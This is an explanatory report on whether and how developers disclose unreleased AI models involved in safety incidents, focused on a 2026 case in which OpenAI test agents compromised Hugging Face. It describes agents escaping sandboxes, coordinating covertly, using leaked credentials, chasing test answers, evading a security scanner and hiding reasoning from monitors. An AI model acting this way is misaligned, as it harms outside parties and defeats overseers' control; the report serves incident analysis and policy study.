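# Disclosing unreleased AI models involved in safety incidents

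## Unreleased models and the Hugging Face incident

An unreleased AI model is one that the public cannot use, whether or not its developer plans to release it. Developers test these models, experiment on them and use them internally. In July 2026, an unreleased model built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where programmers store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI then had to decide what to tell Hugging Face, the authorities and the public about a model that none of them had seen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a similar decision that summer after one of them reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

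Both events were safety incidents, meaning that a model's behaviour caused harm or crossed a boundary its developer had set. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

### Why companies keep models to themselves

An unreleased model is usually one that its developer plans to launch later, called a pre-release model. Every model on sale was once at this stage, between training and launch, while its developer found out what it could do and decided which safeguards it needed. The developer normally publishes a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards, so outsiders will soon learn a fair amount about the model.

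Other models are internal-only, meaning that their developer never launches them. A developer may train one to test an idea or for its own staff to use. The model behind most of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1), was internal-only. OpenAI's technical report on the incident said that the company had trained IM1 for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things, and that only a small number of its staff used it.

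A company's strongest model can be an internal one. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results.

Danger is a newer reason for holding a model back. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. They also said that staff disagree over whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's spokesperson said on the record that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and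 that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. If the companies decide to keep future models internal, outsiders will never test the most capable ones, and the public will know only what the developers choose or are required to publish about them.

A developer intends to release a pre-release model but not an internal-only one, and outsiders cannot check that intention. OpenAI itself mistakenly called IM1 a pre-release model at first and corrected this a week later. Readers also can't tell from the label "internal-only" how closely a model is related to a product. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal-only model took administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI said that model belonged to the same family as Astra, the next model it planned to release, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes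 much of a model's behaviour.

### Why developers test with reduced safeguards

The developer of a commercial model trains it to refuse certain requests, gives it standing instructions (the system prompt), and often runs separate programs, called classifiers, that screen for dangerous activity. In some tests, the developer runs the model with reduced safeguards, weakening these protections or turning them off.

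ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the July incident, shows why a developer might test a model with its safeguards off. As Willison recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), academics at four institutions built it from 898 real software vulnerabilities. For each one, an AI agent has to turn the reported weakness into a working attack. A commercial model with strong safeguards should refuse many of these tasks, so its score would mostly reflect the safeguards. The developer would learn little about what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them, which it needs to know to choose safeguards for the release. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason in its first public statement on the incident, saying that it switches off the production classifiers to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities".

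The filters do get in the way of legitimate work. During the attack, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse the intruder's logs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then ran an openly downloadable model on its own machines.

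This is a good argument for removing refusals and filters, but not for removing supervision. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most of the coding-agent use by its staff. It did not run them on the July tests, although a monitor that only watches need not lower a model's score. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary system prompt and surrounding software.

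Those figures should be read with some caution, because OpenAI produced them afterwards and had tuned its monitor to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. They are still a reason to ask what a company means by "reduced safeguards". The phrase can cover both refusals that a developer turned off for the test and monitoring that it never turned on, but the purpose of the test explains only why the refusals were turned off.

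### What outsiders lose

When a company releases a model, anyone can run it, and researchers can test it and check the claims in its system card. For example, the ExploitGym paper, published in May 2026, compared named models on the same benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while every other combination of model and agent software solved fewer than 15. The testing was not independent of the developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback and helped to run the benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the released OpenAI model that took part in the July incident, on how well it sustains long cyber operations.

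Outsiders cannot run IM1 to check whether it behaves as OpenAI described, and it does not appear in any published ranking. They can use Sol, which has been released, and form a view of what sort of model it is, although they cannot repeat the July test exactly because the public version has its safeguards on. The developer decides whether outsiders can assess an unreleased model in this way. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos when it first announced the model, but ExploitGym could still report a score for it because Anthropic cooperated.

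Keeping a model secret also makes it harder for the victim of an attack to identify the cause. When Hugging Face published its first account of the intrusion, it did not know which model was responsible. It considered whether someone had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its restrictions or used an openly downloadable model that had none. The intrusion actually came from a developer's own test of a model that Hugging Face had never heard of, and it is hard to see how Hugging Face could have considered that possibility.

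### Telling the victim, the regulator and the public

After an incident, a developer may have to inform several audiences. Notification means directly telling an affected third party, which is a person or organisation outside the developer whose systems, accounts or data the model touched. Regulatory reporting means telling a public authority, usually within a legal deadline. The time allowed, called the reporting clock, runs from an event specified in the rule, such as discovery. Public disclosure means telling everyone, usually in a published statement.

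A company can do one of these without the others. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board, although they had permission only to read the site. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by the agents while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. The public learned of the episode because they took their findings to Reuters. OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

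On 7 September, however, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission had received a report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). OpenAI had therefore reported the event to a regulator but left two researchers and a news agency to make it public. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that incident. By then the company had also promised a framework for such disclosures within weeks, Constantin wrote in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026).

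A developer can also notify affected parties without naming them publicly. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI committed to telling the owners of those services directly, and its technical report refers to one of them only as "Organization 1".

### What happened in July 2026

In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks step by step with software tools. OpenAI had not given them internet access or a way to communicate with one another, but from 8 July some of them got around both restrictions. An internal team had noticed similar behaviour in late May. The agents began to look for help with the test and inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.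 Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of its production systems.

No human directed any of this, and the agents' motive, if they can be said to have had one, was narrow. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted. They continued because they had read the public version of the test, which also checks how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's internal version did not check this. According to OpenAI, the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

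Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing the source. OpenAI named its own models as the source on 21 July. Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions over four and a half days. The table combines their findings with OpenAI's.

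| Whose systems | What the agents reached | What they left untouched, as far as investigators found | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, production | 41 worker machines; full control of at least one server; production credentials; limited internal data | Public models, datasets and hosted applications; published software packages | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face, source code | Copies of four private repositories; a draft change to one private repository | Released software: the change never went into use | OpenAI |
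| Hugging Face's customers | Five datasets, apparently connected with the test; operational metadata about search queries | All other customer content and records | Schneier, quoting Hugging Face |
| Modal, a cloud computing company | One customer's application, which became a base for the attack | Modal's own platform | OpenAI |
| "Organization 1" | One user's account, which served as storage | The organisation's own data and systems | OpenAI |
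| OpenAI | Administrator control of a research cluster | Customer data and products | OpenAI |

The agents did little harm to customers relative to the access they had. They held credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, and had administrator-level access to one connected group of servers. They mostly used this access to look for test material. However, one agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and another publicly uploaded a private archive in encrypted form. Someone could reasonably judge the incident's severity by the five datasets or by the credentials, and would reach very different conclusions.

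Agents running on IM1 were responsible for most of the incident. They carried out the main chain of the compromise, entered the code repositories and the messaging platform, and took over the application on Modal. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One repeated an attack that IM1 agents had worked out and ran code on another Hugging Face machine, but its attempts to go further failed. Another read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. The agent that copied private rows into a public dataset was also running on Sol. The version of Sol involved had reduced safeguards and is not the one customers use.

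OpenAI's own investigation is the source for which model did what. Hugging Face could record what the intruder did on its servers, but when it gave its first account it could not tell which model was responsible. OpenAI brought in outside security advisers to check its key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own findings.

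OpenAI stopped all training and use of IM1 on 25 July and locked its files away. It also paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the summer's breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Stanciuc reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, though publicly it said only that it was still assessing their replies.

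The incident raised three questions, the first of which was whether a company should disclose that a stronger, unreleased model took part. OpenAI had to decide within about a day of connecting its tests to the break-in. It could have referred only to "OpenAI models" or named only Sol, which people already knew about, but it chose to add that "an even more capable" model was involved. Three days later, AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details, as Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

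Once a company has mentioned an unreleased model, it has to describe it to readers who cannot check the description against the model. If the company calls the model "more capable", readers are likely to ask how much more capable it is and at which tasks.

The last question is what OpenAI owes to those its model reached. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences and to release the details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The public has heard less from the owners of the four accounts, since OpenAI did not name them all.

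## The case for and against disclosing the model

OpenAI disclosed in its first statement, which Willison quotes, that a stronger unreleased model had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, but did not say how it had trained the model, how large the model was or how its safeguards worked. Many objections to disclosure concern technical details like these, and a company can accept those objections and still disclose that the model was involved.

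### The argument that risk begins before release

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, argued for openness about unreleased models eighteen months before the incident, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). At the time, many developers' safety policies, and METR's own earlier work, focused on testing models before public release. That approach suits a car or a toy, which mainly endangers its buyer, but a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders before it is sold to anyone. Someone may steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody gave it. A test just before launch comes too late to prevent these harms, and the weights can be stolen for as long as the company keeps them, even if nobody uses them.

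METR concluded that if a company imposes a risk on the public, the public should know what the company is doing about it, and independent experts should examine those measures. It also argued that people need to know what AI can do to protect themselves. Its example was an image generator without safeguards, which can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. People who know that such a tool exists can be suspicious of images, which makes them harder to fool.

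METR mainly wanted companies to publish their policies for deciding when to build more powerful models, disclosing dangerous abilities and limiting the risks of internal use. It did not ask them to publish everything. It accepted that keeping a model secret gives it some protection, and it compared a dangerous ability to a newly found software flaw, which a responsible researcher does not announce on the day of discovery. In June 2025 METR followed this with *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which set out its views on the information outsiders need.

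The July incident supports METR's main claim. OpenAI never planned to sell IM1, and a test before launch could not have protected Hugging Face, because the harm happened during a test.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a company write a system card before it starts using a highly capable model internally, and share it with at least the staff who will use the model and selected government bodies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts the secrecy around internal models with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans and results to the regulator before a drug goes on sale.

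Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They want developers to report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if the use of those models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details in confidence. One of their four priority questions is how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, for instance in cyberattack. They concede that outsiders would struggle to check the answers and that a developer could understate its risks. But they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose the deception.

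### What others can do with the information

After an attack, security teams need to know who could repeat it. If Sol had carried out the whole July attack, anyone who found a way around Sol's safeguards might have tried the same thing that week. Only OpenAI had IM1, so defenders had some time before other people could use a model as strong. Naming only Sol would have made a public model look more dangerous than the evidence showed, and referring only to "OpenAI models" would have left defenders to guess who could repeat the attack. The phrase "even more capable" helps defenders decide how urgently to prepare, though not which weakness to fix.

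Hugging Face gained most from learning that the intruder was OpenAI. It then knew who held its copied data and credentials, and whom to ask for logs. Until then, it had to allow for an unknown attacker who might well return. Learning that the main model was unreleased also helped, because Hugging Face did not have to assume that OpenAI's customers could use the same model against it. But OpenAI could have told Hugging Face all of this privately, so the victim's needs are a strong argument for notification and a weaker one for public disclosure.

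The argument for telling the public rests more on what voters and lawmakers can do. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recounts that within a week of OpenAI's statement, AI safety experts were comparing the incident with the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework defines a "critical" level of cyber ability and commits OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches it until suitable safeguards are specified. Platformer asked whether the July model had reached that level and got no answer. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that it had critical cyber abilities. People could not have asked whether the July model had them if OpenAI had left that model out of its statement.

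Lawmakers also used the disclosure. Representative Greg Casar called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the following week, Senator Maria Cantwell cited the disclosure while exploring the need for federal testing of AI models. Senator Josh Hawley later opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless to continue testing after staff had noticed problematic behaviour. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out that the evidence for this charge came from OpenAI's own report of 26 August.

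Other developers can also look for the same fault in their own tests. Anthropic announced its own incidents about a week after OpenAI did, and both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune (2026). Meta reported similar escapes from its test environments. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) lists these cases and quotes a source who said the Hugging Face incident had changed how AI companies think about building stronger models safely.

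The timing does not prove that OpenAI's statement caused anyone else to search. Another developer would also learn more from a description of the weak sandbox and the missing monitor than from knowing that the model was stronger than Sol. This benefit depends on a company explaining what went wrong, which it can do without describing the model in detail.

### Reasons to withhold

Companies have real trade secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that disclosing an internal model's family could alert competitors to a new training run long before any product appeared. Disclosing how much computing power a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy. Kwon and Casper add that information given to a regulator may leak or become public under transparency laws. The usual answer is to publish a summary, give auditors the details in confidence and release some of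 those details later.

A competitor learns much less from knowing that a company has a better unreleased model than from knowing how the company trained it. Anthropic told reporters that it trains "many different exploratory versions" of its models with no plan to release them, and described this as standard practice. Before releasing Mythos, the company published detailed test results and reported a large jump in the model's cyber abilities. Trade secrecy is a good reason to keep training methods private, but it hardly justifies hiding a model's part in an incident.

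The fear of a race is harder to answer, because the existence of a stronger model may be what alarms a rival. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed a model called only "Model 2", which the company did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. The company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but said the jump was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, to Mythos. Despite this restrained description, an AI analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic didn't pause its internal work, it would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work.

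OpenAI's behaviour that month suggests the opposite. It disclosed that Astra might pose critical cyber risks and slowed the release, even though a rival had a strong internal model. Anthropic did not follow, saying that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two companies in one month are not much evidence about races in general. Charnock and colleagues consider the risk minimal overall, although they would keep figures on computing power out of public reports if those figures might push rivals to speed up. That limit seems reasonable for incident reports too. Developers probably already assume that their rivals have better models in-house, and they would react more strongly to numbers than to a sentence confirming it.

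Disclosure might also attract thieves. A model that automates a company's research can be worth more than anything the company sells, and Kwon and Casper warn that governments may try to steal such models. They add that competition discourages companies from paying for the slow, expensive security that would prevent this. METR accepted in 2025 that obscurity offers some protection. It can't offer much, because a group able to break into a leading AI company would presumably guess that the company had unreleased models, and the secret lasts only until an employee talks. METR also cites the danger of theft as one reason the public has a stake in these models. A company should certainly keep private where it stores the weights and who can reach them, but it can do that and still disclose that the model exists.

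Technical detail can help attackers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish a company's methods for shaping a model's behaviour, which it can usually describe safely, from the particular monitors and filters that catch violations. Describing those monitors and filters could show a person or a misbehaving model how to get past them. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses, and nobody would want the company to publish them before fixing them. This objection is sound, but it applies only to technical details, because an attacker can't use the knowledge that an unnamed model took part in a break-in.

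The last objection is that disclosure may penalize honest companies, and leaving out technical details does not weaken it. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks. If it has to publish them all, it may look like the most dangerous company in the industry. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, warn that pressure to disclose could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. Hawley's investigation shows how this might happen, because OpenAI supplied the evidence for the charge of recklessness by publishing its own findings.

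Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential, which would make companies less afraid of scrutiny. But confidentiality also leaves the public uninformed, and a regulator who reads the findings may still object to them. A better reply is that a company can't count on keeping an incident secret, because others may find it first. Outsiders did find the German wiki incident first, but the agents had left thousands of traces on a public site. When an agent misbehaves entirely inside a company's own systems, only the company is likely to know.

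The objection therefore holds. It is best read as a reason for every developer to report under the same rule, since a voluntary system puts the companies that look hardest for incidents at a disadvantage. Under a common rule, companies would still benefit from looking less hard, so someone would also have to check that they were searching.

### The suspicion of advertising

Some readers took OpenAI's statement for an advertisement. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought both companies came out of it looking too good, with OpenAI showing off a frightening ability while presenting itself as responsible. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected to talk of a model "going rogue" because it shifted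 the blame from the people running the experiment to the model.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did little to dispel this when he said that same week that the incident highlighted how good the company's models were at cybersecurity, and that defenders should have these abilities too. Fortune (2026), which reported the remarks, noted that some observers were asking whether OpenAI had staged the incident.

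Platformer, whose columnist has a fiancé at Anthropic, called the idea of a marketing stunt ridiculous, given that OpenAI had lost control of its models and hadn't noticed for days that they had hacked one of its partners. The later damage to OpenAI makes staging even less likely. The company stopped using IM1, paused part of its training and became the subject of a Senate investigation.

Platformer takes more seriously a milder version of the charge, which is that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of what its models can do. The column doubts that this would outweigh the damage of admitting that the company can't control them. That may be right, but a company can suffer a real failure and still write the announcement to its own advantage. Leaving out the details makes the problem worse here, because a statement that calls a secret model "even more capable" and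 adds little else reads like advance publicity.

Hiding the model would not solve this, because it would give readers a false account of what happened. A company can address the suspicion by writing as fully about its own mistakes as about the model's abilities. Hutchins thought the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in running models with fewer guardrails, in a poor sandbox and without enough monitoring to stop them. OpenAI's August report covered much of this, five weeks after the first headlines.

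### What four companies let METR publish

Two months before the break-in, METR showed that outsiders could study internal models and publish conclusions about them without revealing how they worked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

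METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could make public, and METR left the others out of the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits for accuracy or to add information, but the companies had no right to approve the final report. Under some earlier arrangements, METR needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

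METR examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

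Anyone who read this in May had fair warning of what happened in July, when agents far exceeded their permissions to get test answers. The warning did not depend on knowing any model's design, which is good evidence that a company can describe a model's abilities and behaviour without revealing its trade secrets.

The pilot's terms also let the companies keep considerable control. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved unpublished information for the report. Each could remove or anonymise its own unpublished facts, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR disclosed that it let companies leave unannounced and seldom contested redactions because it depends on good relations with them. It also said that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little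 to its assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the participants let it publish uncomfortable ones. But readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* blames these limits on voluntary cooperation and calls on Congress to require companies to provide what METR had to request. The advocacy group wants periodic assessments of each company, with published findings and clearly marked redactions.

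Since then, the heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that this lets evaluators examine internal systems more deeply and under tighter security. This arrangement addresses the fear of leaks well, but how much the public learns still depends on what the evaluators may publish.

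### The staff debate of November 2026

According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an online summary of METR's report, none of the models that METR examined in early 2026 was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. By November, the people who spoke to Mills saw a wide gap between internal models and those the public knew about, and said that internal models had become hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests.

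These employees disagree about what to do. Some think the control problem has a technical solution. Others doubt it and want the companies to stop training new models, which would go much further than keeping finished models in-house. Some favor using the strongest models only internally, with outsiders benefiting from them through products for business, science and mathematics. Several employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profit before safety.

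OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Both replies concern the pace of development, but an outsider would also want to know how well the companies can still supervise the models they are using now.

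METR's more reassuring finding was that the most advanced models of early 2026 needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors that read the reasoning were likely to work. Mills's sources contradict this, saying that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. The sources give no figures, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

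METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. Under the pilot's terms, a company whose internal models had become much harder to supervise could take part, read METR's private report and withdraw without the public hearing of it.

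## Recognising an incident that should be disclosed

A developer can only disclose an incident that it has recognised. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July, before the Hugging Face break-in, but the tests continued. Anthropic's models had been breaking into outside companies' systems since January, but Anthropic did not know until it looked for such incidents in late July.

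### From a signal to a decision

Staff need a procedure that they can start before they know how serious an event is. Five steps would have covered the incidents of 2026:

1. Notice the signal. It may be an automated alert, an employee's observation, an unexplained outage or news of an attack elsewhere. All reports should go into one log, so that somebody can connect an odd event in May with another in June.
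2. Decide whether the model crossed a boundary. Compare what it did with what the developer permitted, in its instructions, its access settings or the design of the sandbox. A model that reaches the internet through a connection left open by mistake has still crossed a boundary. Pause the run at this point if the answer is yes or unclear.
3. Look for outside effects. Search the logs for every outside system the model contacted, every credential it used and everything it posted. Until that search is finished, the effects are unknown, which is different from there being none.
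4. Grade the severity, counting the access the model gained as well as the damage it did. The first grade will often be wrong, so someone has to revisit it as the facts come in.
5. Name the person who decides on disclosure. It should not be whoever runs the test or sells the model. If that person decides against disclosure, they should write down why, and a board committee should be able to read the reasons.

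The last step matters most when staff and executives disagree. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks about the agents on the German wiki and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not rule out pressure from other executives. A signed decision would at least show who chose not to disclose the incident and why.

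### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

The early problems involved Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own servers to supply agents with software packages. On 12 May, an agent used it to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, using the package server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used it to reach the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several instances of disallowed internet access.

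Under a working escalation rule, OpenAI would have treated this as an incident the same day, because the agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. It would have paused the affected runs and searched for outside effects. That search could have found that on 26 May, agents created a repository on Hugging Face, using access tokens that users had accidentally exposed, and set up a small application there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in. But Hugging Face could have learned more than six weeks before the break-in that OpenAI's agents were using its customers' credentials.

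Late May was also the best time to correct the models. OpenAI trained IM1 while the message board and the internet route were open. It later found that serious unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to IM1. If OpenAI had stopped the training in late May, it might have kept IM1 from learning this behaviour.

On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not need to stop. A good rule would stop the run once responders had confirmed the scanning, rather than leave the choice to whoever is on call, and would allow only a named senior person to restart it. Investigators would then have had a good chance of finding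 the two administrator accounts that agents had created on the server the day before. With a shared log, they would also have known that this was the second such case in about a month.

The agents kept working on the server until it failed late on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI opened a security incident, found that someone had gained administrator control, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. These steps were a sound response to a broken server, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why communication between the agents mattered. Responders had seen the board eight days before. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

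In this case, the rule should have made the restart a separate decision from the repair. Before approving the restart, someone would have had to explain why the agents attacked the server and what would stop them from trying another way in. Repairing the known flaw was not enough, because the agents found a different one. A delay alone would not have protected Hugging Face either if OpenAI had then restarted the same models with the same sandbox and no monitor.

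News from outside a company can also signal an incident. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's agents had been sending one another requests for test material from Hugging Face since 8 July. As a precaution, any company running cyber tests that week could have searched its test logs for "Hugging Face" with little effort.

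OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

### OpenAI's revised response plan

OpenAI had a written procedure for detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued on 28 May, two days after the agents first reached the internet through Artifactory. The company explains that agents can misbehave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The team that noticed something odd in May was looking at model behaviour, while the people who responded in July were looking at a compromised server.

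In August, OpenAI said it was adding a protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan for misalignment, meaning cases where a model does not follow human intentions. The protocol will set severity levels and the response each requires. Behaviours that may trigger escalation include trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission and defeating a third party's security controls. The plan will also specify which teams must take part and who can pause a run, isolate a system, coordinate notification of affected parties or approve a restart.

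These triggers depend on what a model does, so staff would not have to wait for evidence of harm. All three missed signals would have qualified.

OpenAI has also linked its monitors to automatic alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have required responders to stop the test on 27 June, when they had established that the alert was real. On 19 July, the alert that finally led OpenAI to the break-in came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took control of a host machine. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come before both.

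The rule works only if someone grades the alert as severe, and in August OpenAI was still developing its grading framework. The plan's example decisions also included notifying affected parties but did not include telling the public. OpenAI addressed public disclosure on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. It was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

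### The model that posted to GitHub

On 20 July, the day it linked its tests to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published an account of a different incident in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The incident involved an unreleased general-purpose model built to work alone for long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Staff had set it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked this, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its entry.

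OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those six entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

The model disobeyed an instruction and escaped from a sandbox, but the effect outside the sandbox was harmless and even helped the other contestants. OpenAI paused internal use because of this and similar events. In one of them, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and deliberately worked around a security scanner. OpenAI built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access, "several weeks" before publishing the account.

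OpenAI gave no reason for publishing on that date. It most likely waited until it had a remedy to describe. The post describes the failure, then the repair and the model's return to use, and presents the episode as evidence for introducing models gradually and learning from problems. Hugging Face's announcement four days earlier may have led OpenAI to publish sooner, but the post does not mention Hugging Face or otherwise suggest this.

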